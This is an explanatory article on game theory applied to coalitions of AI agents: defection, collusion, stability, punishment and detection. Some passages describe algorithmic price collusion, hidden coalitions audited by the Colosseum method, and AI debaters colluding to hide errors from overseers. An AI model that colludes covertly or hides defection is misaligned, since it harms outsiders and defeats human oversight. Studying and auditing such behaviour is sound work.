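# Coalitions of AI Agents: How Defection Is Detected, Penalised and Prevented

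## What a coalition of agents is and what counts as defection

A coalition of AI agents is a group of AI agents that coordinate their actions towards a shared goal. The members may work for one owner or several, and they may have agreed explicitly or settled into a common practice. A member can often do better for itself by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. Most of the vocabulary for describing this problem comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

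Suppose three manufacturers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each have an AI agent buy their parts. All three lose money to suppliers that deliver late or ship faulty goods, so the agents agree to send one another a weekly report on every supplier they have used. This works for some weeks, until Birch's agent finds a small supplier that is cheap, punctual and almost fully booked. It leaves that supplier out of its report and keeps the remaining capacity for Birch, but still reads the other two agents' reports.

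In this setting, an agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with some independence. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a wide survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reserve the word for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, though they acknowledge that the boundary is not always clear. They use "principal" for the party an agent acts for; here the principals are the three companies. Many recent studies concern language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions, uses tools and exchanges messages.

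The three purchasing agents form a coalition with a narrow shared goal, which is to avoid bad suppliers. Each company is still free to want the best suppliers for itself, and this can bring them into conflict. The agents have agreed to include every supplier in the report. Defection is an action that breaks the agreement, usually for the defector's own gain, and silence counts as an action here. The agents also meet every week and keep the earlier reports, which makes them a persistent group, meaning one whose members meet repeatedly and can carry information from one meeting to the next.

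Formal theory often uses "coalition" more loosely. In *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, the economist Ray applies the word to any nonempty subset of the players, so three agents have seven possible coalitions, counting each agent alone. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) adds preferences that depend only on who is in an agent's own group. Each language-model agent ranks groups by their total value divided by the number of members. This suits agents sharing a task better than rival buyers, since a group that Birch and Cedar form without Alder may matter a good deal to Alder.

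### The prisoner's dilemma

In a single week with only Alder and Birch, each agent either shares its report (cooperates) or withholds it (defects). The first number in each cell is Alder's payoff and the second is Birch's.

| | Birch cooperates | Birch defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Alder defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Birch cooperates, Alder gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Birch defects, Alder gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Alder gets one more unit by defecting whatever Birch does, so defection is its dominant strategy. The same holds for Birch, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would have got 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because neither can gain by changing its move alone.

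Any payoffs in the same order produce the same result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) labels them temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoff, here 3, 2, 1 and 0. It points out that an agent has to know only its own payoffs for the argument to work, and doesn't have to think about its partner at all. With these numbers, taking turns at exploiting each other would average 1.5 a week for each agent, compared with 2 for steady cooperation, so cooperating is also the best the pair can do over time. Whether cooperation can last depends on what a defector can expect in later rounds.

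With more members, the same structure appears as a public goods game. Suppose each of the three agents can put one unit of effort into a common database, the pooled effort doubles in value, and each agent receives a third of the result whether or not it contributed. An agent gets back only two thirds of a unit for each unit it puts in, so it always does better by holding back. Yet each agent ends with 2 units if everybody contributes and only 1 if nobody does.

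Even agents with nearly the same goal can have reason to defect. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which two agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, and human users care only about that overall quality. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower number, which the agents split if they choose the same one. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. If both choose 6, each gets 8, but an agent that drops to 5 gets 9, and so on down. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives each agent 2 and makes the service worthless. A bonus of 4 is not small on a scale of 7, but Conitzer and Oesterheld note that a finer scale can bring the agents' interests arbitrarily close to the users' without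 preventing the collapse in quality.

### Who enforces the agreement

Whether Birch's agent keeps its word depends a good deal on whether anyone can make it do so. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) introduced a distinction that game theory still uses. In a cooperative game, the players can communicate and form coalitions "which will be enforced by an umpire". In a non-cooperative game, there is no umpire and each player acts for itself. The names are misleading, because most research on how cooperation arises among self-interested agents, including Conitzer and Oesterheld's, uses non-cooperative theory.

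An umpire, such as a court or a trading platform, can change the payoffs above by fining every defector. Suppose the fine is 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 1.5 instead of 3, less than the 2 from cooperating, and defecting against a defector yields −0.5, less than the 0 from cooperating. Cooperation therefore dominates, as it would with any fine above 1, provided that the umpire always detects the defection and fines the right agent. The companies could appoint such an umpire by contract. As of 2025, however, Hammond and colleagues judged the rules on AI agents' contractual obligations and on accountability for the harm they cause to be underdeveloped.

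If no outside party can enforce an agreement, it has to be self-enforcing, which means it lasts only as long as the parties find it worth keeping. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, examined players who can discuss their plans freely but cannot bind themselves, which is roughly the position of three agents with a message channel and no contract. They showed that an agreement can fail even when no single member gains by leaving. Suppose each agent earns 2 in the full group and 1 if it leaves alone, but two agents that leave together can share a scarce supplier and earn 2.5 each. Any two agents would then leave together, although none would leave alone. Bernheim and colleagues call an agreement "coalition-proof" only if it is efficient and also withstands this kind of joint departure, so a group without outside enforcement has to watch for joint defection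 as well as individual defection.

### Failures that look like defection

Alder's agent cannot tell why a supplier is missing from Birch's report, because the report looks the same whatever the reason. Birch's agent may have withheld the name to secure the capacity, which is defection. It may have filed the supplier under the wrong name by mistake. It may be unable to comply, because it has no access to new accounts in Birch's database or because the model loses track of the rule during a long task. Or it may have refused on principle because it concluded that the report would help the group do harm.

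Agents can fail one another badly even when their interests don't conflict. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on the American convention that drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. An observer who penalised the drivers for obstruction would have penalised agents that were following the rules they had learned.

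The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* raises a related doubt about experiments in which language models play games like the one above. If a model is poor at pursuing a goal, neither its "defection" nor its "cooperation" may reflect any strategy, and the cooperation could falsely reassure people. The essay concerned the models of 2025, and incompetence is a less likely explanation for what more capable models do. Its distinction between capability (what an agent is able to do) and propensity (what it tends to do) still seems right for Birch, which can have defected by not reporting the supplier only if it was able to report it.

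Further evidence can sometimes distinguish between a slip, incapacity and defection. A slip should be corrected when Alder's agent asks again. Incapacity should leave gaps even where Birch gains nothing by silence, whereas gaps caused by defection should occur mostly where Birch benefits from them. This evidence is not conclusive, because a capable defector can apologise, supply the missing entry and pass the omission off as a slip.

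Refusing to join is different from defecting, because an agent that declines before it has agreed to anything breaks no agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "optional" prisoner's dilemma with a third move, staying out, which gives both players a payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation; 1.5 would fit the numbers here. If an agent stays out, a partner that was ready to cooperate gets 1.5 instead of the 0 it would get if the agent defected. Defection also stops being dominant, since an agent that expects its partner to defect does better to stay out. The harder case is an agent that joins, discovers what the plan is for, and stops. It breaks the agreement, though not for gain, and if it announces that it has stopped, the others at least do not act on a false belief. Whether it deserves a penalty depends on what the plan would have done to people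 outside the group.

### When cooperation is collusion

Suppose that the three purchasing agents also agree never to pay any supplier more than a fixed price. The coalition still has a rule, a common benefit and a temptation to cheat, but its gains now come from the suppliers. Birch's agent would defect by offering more, which would benefit the suppliers.

Hammond and colleagues observe that collusion has no universal definition but generally means "secretive cooperation between two or more parties" at the expense of others. For AI they use a broader notion, unwanted cooperation between AI systems, because the traditional marks of collusion fit software poorly. A simple trading algorithm may have nothing one could call intent, and existing law may not cover what it does. Agents can also coordinate through a common cause, without sending each other anything that looks like a message. Even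 agents that were never rivals, because their interests coincide from the start, can collude if what they jointly pursue is harmful.

"Unwanted" does not specify who must object, and the three companies may want the price cap. A more workable test is whether the cooperation harms outsiders or breaks the rules of the wider system. German petrol prices are an example of such harm. Filling stations there began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and research that Hammond and colleagues cite found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets generally. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their pricing to collude.

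*Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing groups of AI agents, measures such harm. The whole group has an official objective, and a coalition inside it pursues a hidden one. The method measures collusion by how far the result on the official objective falls below a reference outcome. It also allows for partly compromised agents by giving each agent a weight, λ, that sets the trade-off between the two objectives. An agent with a weight of 0 serves only the official objective. Partial compromise seems realistic for language models, since a persuasive message can win an agent over in part, and more at one turn than at the next.

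So loyalty to a coalition is not good in itself. A penalty that keeps Birch's agent honest about delivery dates could also keep it loyal to the price cap. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that some AI safety methods, such as debate, set AI systems against each other and depend on their not cooperating. If two debaters agree to hide each other's errors, the people overseeing them are better off if one defects.

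### What is different about AI agents

The most basic difference between coalitions of AI agents and those of people or companies is that an owner can copy an agent at very little cost. An agent may therefore meet its own copy in a prisoner's dilemma, and theorists disagree about what it should then do. One argument is that the copy will choose whatever the agent chooses, so cooperating brings a payoff of 2 and defecting brings 1. The standard reply is that neither choice causes the other, so defection still dominates. Cooperation may not require exact copies. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) proves that agents that observe only a single number indicating how similar they are can reach the same cooperative outcomes as agents that can read each other's full code.

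Separate companies may also unintentionally end up with near-copies of the same agent. Few developers can afford to train the most capable models, and Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models. If Alder, Birch and Cedar all rent the same model, one flaw can make all three agents fail together. Matching behaviour is then weak evidence of a pact, because the shared model could produce it without one.

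A persistent group needs memory, but an AI agent's owner can edit what the agent remembers. Alder could delete the record of Birch's omission, by accident or as part of a settlement, and its agent would deal with Birch next week as if nothing had happened. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that designers may build in forgetting on purpose, for privacy. Forgetting can even help trust, because an agent that credibly commits to erasing what it learns is safer to confide in than a person, who cannot forget at will.

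Birch could also shut down its agent and start another under a new name. Where that is easy, a bad record does a defector little harm, so Hammond and colleagues expect little trust by default in agents that deployers can create and destroy at will. They suggest giving agents unique identifiers, which others could use to build a reputation system.

The last property is that others can, in principle, inspect an agent's code and run it in advance. Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate the effect with a game in which one player may send another $10, the sum triples on the way, and the recipient may return any part of the $30. A selfish recipient returns nothing, so a sender who foresees this sends nothing. But if the sender can first simulate the recipient, the recipient must consider that it may be in the simulation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) notes that an agent can't tell a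 good enough simulation from reality. Returning $15 might then be sensible, because if the recipient is being simulated, this persuades the sender to send the real $10.

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that when distrust of one agent is the only obstacle to cooperation, letting the other agent simulate it makes outcomes possible that are better for both. They also found settings in which simulation leaves both strictly worse off. In practice, companies seldom show their code to competitors, and in 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no practical application in which agents read each other's code to establish trust.

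## Theory: which coalitions form and which break apart

Members that have kept every promise may still leave a coalition if they can do better elsewhere. Cooperative game theory studies when this happens, assuming that groups can enforce their internal agreements. It starts from the characteristic function v, which specifies the total value each possible coalition can secure for itself, but not how its members divide that value.

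Suppose the agents of Alder, Birch and Cedar can pool their orders to get bulk discounts. An agent that buys alone saves nothing, any two that pool their orders save 6, and all three together, called the grand coalition, save 8. The characteristic function assigns these values to the coalitions. The grand coalition saves the most, since a pair and a lone agent save only 6 between them.

### The core

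The core is the set of divisions of the grand coalition's value that no subgroup can improve on by leaving. Write a, b and c for the shares of Alder, Birch and Cedar. The shares add up to 8, and no pair gains by leaving only if

a + b ≥ 6, a + c ≥ 6 and b + c ≥ 6.

Adding these conditions counts every share twice, so twice the total must be at least 18, which means the total must be at least 9. The agents have only 8, so every division leaves some pair with less than 6, and the core is empty. For example, an equal split gives each agent 2⅔, so any pair gets 5⅓ but could have 6.

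A breakaway pair is no more stable, because the agent left out can always make one of the pair a better offer. If Alder and Birch leave and take 3 each, Cedar has nothing and can offer Birch 4 to change partners, keeping 2. Alder then has nothing and can offer Cedar 3 instead of 2.

If the full group saves 9, the three conditions hold only if every pair gets exactly 6. That leaves 3 for the remaining agent, so the core contains only one division, 3 each. If the group saves 10, many divisions are stable, namely all those that give no agent more than 4. A split of 5, 3 and 2 is unstable because Birch and Cedar get only 5 together and could save 6 by leaving. They would leave, although neither has deceived anyone. Alder may see this as disloyalty, but a split of 4, 3 and 3 would have kept them without a penalty.

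A group can stay together in practice even when the core is empty. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over 12 points, which any two could share without the third. The core of this game is empty because satisfying every pair would take 18 points. Yet 57.8% of the agreements included all three players. The same three people played ten rounds together, so they may have feared being left out of the next agreement, or they may have thought it unfair to exclude someone. The core accounts for neither motive. The screen labelled some players as AI, though all were human, and in groups where only some players had this label, they earned less than the others even when all three agreed.

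### Fair shares and stable shares

The best-known rule for fair division is the Shapley value. It gives each agent the average of what it adds when it joins the group, taken over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. In the bulk-buying example the agents are interchangeable, so each gets a third of the total.

The rule can give agents unequal shares when they contribute different things. Suppose Alder has a warehouse, while Birch and Cedar have one van each. The warehouse and one van together earn 6, a second van adds nothing, and neither the warehouse nor the vans earn anything alone. Alder adds 6 in the four of the six possible orders of arrival where it doesn't arrive first, so its Shapley value is 4. Birch adds 6 only in the one order where Alder arrives first and Birch second, so its value is 1, and Cedar's is also 1.

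This division is not stable, because Alder and Birch get 5 between them and could earn 6 without Cedar. The only division in the core gives Alder everything. If either van owner received anything, Alder and the other van owner could do better by themselves. A fair division can therefore be unstable even when a stable one exists, and the stable one can look very unfair.

If an agent always adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one, the Shapley value, which pays agents by their average contribution, lies in the core, meaning that no group of agents could earn more by leaving. Teams of AI agents often have the opposite property, because a second coder or fact-checker usually adds less than the first. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) models teams with such diminishing returns and points out that their Shapley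 value is not guaranteed to lie in the core. An operator that pays agents strictly by contribution may therefore give some of them a reason to leave.

### When members cannot bargain over shares

In a hedonic game, each agent cares only about who is in its own coalition. Agents have nothing to bargain over, because membership alone determines what each one gets. The bulk-buying example becomes a hedonic game if every group must share its savings equally. An agent then gets 0 alone, 3 in a pair and 2⅔ in the full group.

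Theorists use several tests of stability for such games. A partition, a division of all the agents into separate groups, is Nash-stable if no single agent would rather move to another group or be alone. It is core-stable if no set of agents could form a new group that makes them all better off.

The full group of three is Nash-stable, because an agent that leaves by itself drops from 2⅔ to 0, but it is not core-stable, because two agents that leave together get 3 each. If Alder and Birch form a pair and Cedar is alone, the partition is not Nash-stable, because Cedar would gain by joining the pair. It is core-stable, however, because Alder and Birch already get the most that any group can give them. Cedar could previously lure Birch away with a bigger share, but the equal-sharing rule now forbids that.

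Nash stability assumes an agent can join a group without its members' consent. A weaker test, individual stability, counts a move only if it makes no member of the receiving group worse off. The pair passes this test because Alder and Birch would each lose a third of a unit by admitting Cedar. Whether a coalition of AI agents holds together can therefore depend on who controls admission.

### Joint departures without enforcement

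All of this assumes that a breakaway group can rely on its members. The coalition-proof equilibrium of Bernheim and colleagues drops that assumption. In the earlier scarce-supplier example, each agent earned 2 in the full group, but two that left together could earn 2.5 each.

An older test, strong Nash equilibrium, rejects an agreement if any set of members could gain by changing their plans together. The full group fails this test. Moreno and Wooders (1996) consider it too strict because it counts departures that would not last. Coalition-proof equilibrium counts only self-enforcing departures, where no smaller set of the leavers would gain by a further self-enforcing departure. The definition therefore starts with single agents and builds up to pairs and then larger groups.

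Suppose that once two agents have left, either can grab the supplier's whole capacity and earn 3, leaving the other with 0. If both grab, they earn 1 each. Each does better by grabbing whatever the other does, so their plan to share is not self-enforcing. They should expect to earn 1 each, less than the 2 each had in the full group. The full group is coalition-proof in this case because the two agents cannot trust each other to share after leaving.

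Better tools for trust can therefore weaken a large coalition as well as strengthen it. If two agents could inspect each other's code and confirm that neither would betray the other, their joint departure would become credible. The definition also covers only betrayal within the departing group, so it misses cases where one of the leavers makes a new deal with the agent left behind.

### Whether agents reach full cooperation

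An arrangement may be stable even if the agents never reach it. Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, studies both which arrangements are stable and which ones agents reach, using a model where far-sighted players repeatedly sign and end binding agreements. Small agreements can be nested inside larger ones. Everyone covered by a new agreement must consent to it, and the signatories share whatever it adds to the existing situation. Ending an agreement also ends any larger one built on it.

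Heitzig proves that the grand coalition never dissolves once the players have reached it. In the earlier example, where the core is empty, suppose Alder and Birch already have a pact that gives them 3 each. Cedar then joins and adds 2, which the three share equally. Birch and Cedar now get 4⅓ together, though they could get 6 as a pair. To form that pair, Birch would have to end its pact with Alder. It could have done that before Cedar joined, and if it had preferred to, it would not have signed the larger agreement.

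Reaching the grand coalition is harder. Heitzig proves that three players always reach it, and that larger groups do too if the players care little about the future or if the dispute over shares is small compared with the gain from full cooperation. Otherwise the players might form and dissolve smaller agreements forever. A player who benefits from the current arrangement can refuse to sign, because signing would fix the shares at a bad moment for that player, and the player with this advantage may change from round to round. It is an open question whether this endless cycling can happen in the final version of the model.

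Speed makes the problem worse. When negotiators can make a new offer every few seconds, they lose almost nothing if a round ends without agreement, so they can hold out for a better share. Heitzig notes that automated negotiators would operate under these conditions. The results also depend on unlimited, binding side payments, which agents from separate companies may not be able to make.

### Searching for the best partition

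An operator that owns all the agents may not care which of them would gain by leaving a coalition. It wants the partition with the highest total value, which is hard to find because the number of partitions grows so quickly. Three agents can be partitioned in 5 ways, ten in 115,975 and twenty in about 52 trillion.

Exact algorithms reuse partial results to avoid listing every way of splitting the agents into coalitions. With the three purchasing agents, such an algorithm first finds that each pair is worth more together (6) than apart (0), and stores the 6. It then compares the full group's value of 8 with the value of the best split, which is the stored 6 for a pair plus 0 for the remaining agent. The work still roughly triples with each additional agent.

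*Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that saves time by not splitting groups of certain sizes. With four agents, for instance, it can reach every kind of partition by splitting only groups of four and two, so it never has to split a group of three. Its worst-case time was 0.011 seconds for 15 agents, 1 second for 20 and 7.9 seconds for 22. If the time kept tripling with each added agent, 30 agents would take about 14 hours and 40 agents about a century.

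These times do not include the work of valuing each coalition. Twenty agents can form more than a million coalitions. If the only way to value a team of language-model agents is to run it on the task, measuring every team would become impractical with far fewer agents than it would take to slow the search.

Practical methods therefore look for a good answer, which may not be the best. *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2014) describes an algorithm that stores the best partition it has found so far, so the user can stop it early. In a hard case with 25 agents, it reached 90% of the best possible value in about a tenth of the time it needed to find the optimum. In *Task Allocation via Coalition Formation Among Autonomous Agents*, Shehory and Kraus (1995) proposed an algorithm that the agents run among themselves, and the amount by which its result can fall short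 of the best has a guaranteed limit. Their *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation* (1998) presents several such methods for matching groups to tasks.

Eslami's algorithm for language-model agents picks a single team for a single task. It starts with an empty team and calculates how much value each available agent would add. If the best candidate would add more value than it costs to run, the algorithm adds that agent and repeats the calculation; otherwise it stops. In a simulation with eight candidates, this achieved 99.5% of the best possible net value with about two agents per task. Running all eight and letting them communicate with each other achieved 38.8%.

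The figure fell to as low as 66% when the estimates of value were noisy or when agents were worth more in combination than separately. The warehouse example shows the problem with combinations, because neither Alder nor a van owner adds anything to an empty team, so the algorithm would stop at once and forgo the 6. Like the exact methods, the algorithm also searches for the team that is best for the operator, and self-interested agents might not stay in that team.

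### A model of coalitions among language-model agents

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* combines several of these ideas and tests them on real LLMs. Each agent has scores between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A group's value is its highest score in each skill, averaged across the three skills, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3, where k is the number of members. Each member's payoff is an equal share of that value.

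The cost grows faster than the group does. It is 0.15 for one agent, 0.37 for two, 0.63 for three and 1.22 for five. The highest possible average score is 1, so no group of five or more can have a positive value. When the researchers replaced the factor 0.15 with values from 0.10 to 0.20, average group size fell from 2.4 at the lowest value to 1.8 at the highest. The smaller groups were slightly more stable but gave less accurate answers.

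Working together can reduce agents' performance, though the size of the loss surely varies. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two copies of a model, each given half of the information, with one copy given all of it. Across 11 models, the pairs mostly did worse. The weakest models lost about half of their success rate, often because they invented facts or failed to ask their partner for missing information. The loss shrank steadily as models became more capable, so an estimate fitted to models from 2024 probably understates how large a group of current agents can usefully be.

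Some games of this kind have no stable partition. In the paper's example, a strong agent earns 0.85 alone and a weak agent earns 0.25 alone, but each would earn about 0.32 if they worked together. The weak agent gains by joining the strong one, which then gains by leaving, so no partition is Nash-stable.

To rule this out, the main theorem assumes that any move that benefits the agent making it also raises the total value of all groups, and that more capable agents are never worth less to a group than less capable ones. It also assumes that the payoffs from different groups are either equal or at least a fixed gap apart, and that agents reliably recognise the better group, with a margin of error below half that gap. If agents then move one at a time, every move raises the total. The total can take only a limited number of values, so the moves eventually stop at a Nash-stable partition.

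The agents in the experiments did not meet the last condition. Half the gap was about 0.04, while the measured margins of error were 0.14 for Claude 3, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3. The paper therefore adds a weaker result, a minimum probability of stability that depends on how consistently agents answer the same question. For six agents, this minimum is 35%. But the calculation uses a factor of 0.90 that was estimated from the experiments. With the theoretical minimum for that factor, about 0.38, the guarantee falls to roughly 14%.

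The researchers ran 2,400 episodes. In the main setting, six agents, two from each of the three model families, sorted themselves into groups to answer a question. One agent could move per round, for up to 30 rounds. The researchers compared ways of prompting an agent to decide whether to move. Their own method, Coalition-of-Thought, instructs the agent to consider the members' skills, how well those skills complement one another, the likely performance and the cost of coordination before deciding.

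| Way of asking | Nash-stable outcomes | Consistency of preferences | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 41.8% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Majority vote over several lines of reasoning | 62.7% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Coalitions were more stable when agents stated their preferences consistently. In one unstable episode, an agent repeatedly joined and left the same group because its stated preference kept changing. It had no plan to exploit its partners, though they might have taken its behaviour for disloyalty. Stability fell as the number of agents grew, from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

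But these outcomes were probably not stable in the theory's sense. By the paper's formula, each of the six agents would earn at least 0.51 alone and less than 0.20 in any group. The only Nash-stable partition would be all six working alone, yet the groups averaged 2.1 members. The researchers tested stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, so the 73.2% measures whether agents said they were content where they were. Even random groupings passed this test in 28.3% of episodes. The result is still useful, since an agent that wants to stay presumably will, but it doesn't show that the agents had found the groups that served them best.

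*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a later doctoral thesis by the paper's first author, raises further doubt. It reports the same 73.2% for tests with 4, 8 and 16 agents, while the paper reports it for six. The thesis also states that its stability guarantee covers only moves by single agents, so two or more might still gain by leaving together. The guaranteed minimum probability of stability is 1 minus the number of agents times their error rate, minus a further allowance for limited foresight. With the thesis's GPT-4 error rate of 0.157, this minimum drops below zero at seven agents, so it guarantees nothing.

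### What happens after a broken promise

In all these models, an agent that is unhappy with its group leaves openly, whereas Birch's agent stayed and secretly broke the reporting rule. A characteristic function cannot represent this, because it gives a pair's earnings as 6 on the assumption that both members do what they agreed. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* likewise assumes that agents report their preferences truthfully. It also puts each agent in exactly one group, which excludes a hidden coalition inside a larger one.

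The models also leave out reputation, so an agent that has left three groups can join a fourth as easily as any other agent with the same skills. In Heitzig's model, a player that ends an agreement returns everyone to the earlier situation and is not penalised.

A small exit fee can keep a group together. Suppose that each agent must pay ⅓ to leave the bulk-buying group, which saves 8 and has an empty core. Two agents that leave together now get 3 each minus ⅓, which is the same 2⅔ they would get from an equal split, so no pair gains by leaving. But an exit fee would not deter Birch's agent, which does not intend to leave. To deter it, the others have to notice that it left out a supplier and make Birch lose more in later weeks than it gained from the omission.

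## Theory: when the threat of punishment prevents defection

When Birch's agent withholds its report and Alder's agent shares its own, Birch gets 3 instead of 2, a gain of 1. If Alder's agent then stops sharing, each gets 1 instead of 2, so Birch loses 1 in every later week. This threat deters Birch only if Birch can expect enough later weeks. The continuation probability, written δ, is the chance that another round follows this one. Economists often read δ as patience instead, meaning how much a player values the next round's payoff compared with this round's, and the calculations are the same.

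The simplest threat is grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until someone defects and then defecting for ever. Suppose both agents follow it. An agent that keeps cooperating expects 2 + 2δ + 2δ² and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). An agent that defects gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperating is at least as good if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

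The term δ/(1 − δ) is the expected number of further rounds. At δ = 1/2 it equals 1, so by defecting Birch gains 1 today and expects to lose 1 later. The threat also has to deter defection in the week when the gain is largest. If Birch's agent finds a supplier that is worth 10 extra units to hide, the threat deters it only if it expects at least ten more rounds, which requires a δ of at least 0.91.

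### What patient agents can sustain

Grim trigger is one case of a more general result, the folk theorem. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) gave a version with simple threats. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than some Nash equilibrium of a single round would. They do this by threatening to switch to that equilibrium forever after any defection.

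Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended this to nearly every outcome that gives each player more than its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the other players can force on it. In the prisoner's dilemma that payoff is 1, because an agent can always get at least 1 by defecting. In other games, punishers can push a defector's payoff below what it would get in any one-round equilibrium, but they may lower their own payoffs too. An agent may then become a second-order free rider, keeping agreements but leaving the punishment to others. For three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin's solution is to punish the defector for a limited time and then give the punishers slightly higher payoffs. A player that fails to punish is punished next.

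This works only if the group can reward its members separately. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a game in which three players always receive the same payoff. Two of them can hold the third to 0 in any round, but they get 0 as well, and no credible threat can keep the average payoff below 1/4. A team of AI agents with a single shared reward would have the same problem, because it could not use that reward to punish one member alone.

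The folk theorem shows that many outcomes are possible, but it does not predict which one agents will reach. Permanent defection is always an equilibrium, and so are some very unfair arrangements. Suppose that Birch's agent withholds its report in two weeks out of every five while Alder's agent shares every time. Alder averages 1.2 and Birch 2.4. If both are patient enough, Alder will accept this, because permanent defection would bring Alder an average of only 1.

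The conditions also don't depend on whether the agreement is good. The same threats can sustain the purchasing agents' price cap, because the calculation doesn't include the suppliers' losses.

The standard theory also considers only defection by one player at a time. Ali and Liu (2026) allow groups to act jointly. In the earlier scarce-supplier example, a threat to cut off defectors would not deter the departing pair if the two could trust each other.

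### Missed and late detection

So far Alder's agent has noticed every defection at once. Suppose instead that it detects each one with probability q. Birch still gains 1 by defecting, but it now loses 1 in later rounds only if Alder's agent notices. The threat works if q × δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which gives

δ ≥ 1/(1 + q).

Delaying punishment has a similar effect. If punishment begins only after L rounds of defection, the defector collects 3 in each of those rounds and 1 in each round afterwards. Cooperation then requires δ^L to be at least 1/2, or δ ≥ 0.5^(1/L). Since δ^L is the chance that the group lasts L more rounds, the group must have at least an even chance of lasting until the punishment starts.

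| Detection | Smallest δ that deters | Expected further rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Every defection, at once | 0.50 | 1 |
| Half of defections, at once | 0.67 | 2 |
| One defection in ten, at once | 0.91 | 10 |
| Certain, but punishment starts after 5 rounds | 0.87 | 6.7 |

A harsher penalty could in principle make up for poor detection. But if the partners' only penalty is to stop cooperating, they cannot push Birch's payoff below 1. If that is not enough to deter defection, they need better detection, a longer relationship or an outside party that can impose fines.

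These thresholds also suggest that making defection harder to detect can break up a harmful coalition. If suppliers keep their prices confidential, Alder's agent can rarely tell that Birch's agent has paid more than the cap. Lowering q from 1 to 0.1 raises the required δ from 0.50 to 0.91, so many groups that could have enforced the cap no longer can. The economist George Stigler thought secret price cutting was the greatest obstacle to a cartel whose market other firms could not easily enter.

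### False alarms

A group can also wrongly accuse honest members. Suppose no member of a group of ten ever defects, but the group wrongly judges each member to have defected with probability ε = 1% per round, independently of the others. The chance that it accuses at least one member in a given round is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. Under grim trigger, the first false accusation ends cooperation for good. About half of such groups would collapse within seven rounds, and only about one in 200 would survive a year of weekly rounds.

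False alarms weaken deterrence as well, because an agent that expects cooperation to end soon anyway has less to lose. Suppose Alder and Birch rely on one shared warning sign, such as a late delivery from a supplier that neither had reported. It appears with probability a when both cooperate and with the higher probability b when one defects. Adapted to the payoffs used here, a condition that Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5—6*, of an MIT course on game theory, derives for grim trigger becomes

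δ ≥ 1/(1 + b − 2a).

With b = 50% and no false alarms, δ must be at least 0.67. If the false alarm rate a is 10%, the minimum rises to 0.77. If the warning is less than twice as likely after a defection as after honest conduct, no value of δ is high enough to prevent defection.

Once players are patient enough for grim trigger to sustain cooperation, more patience lowers their average payoff. With a false-alarm rate of a = 10%, the average payoff per round falls from 1.53 at δ = 0.9 to 1.09 at δ = 0.99, because the longer the relationship could last, the larger the share of it that follows the first false alarm.

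### Temporary punishment

The obvious remedy is to punish for a while and then resume cooperation. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed a cartel that does this. Its members agree to restrict output to keep the price high. They can observe the market price but not one another's output, and the price also falls when demand is weak. So they agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, all members compete normally for a fixed period and then restrict output again. A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes a period of competition more likely. In equilibrium, the extra profit exactly balances the expected loss from that competition.

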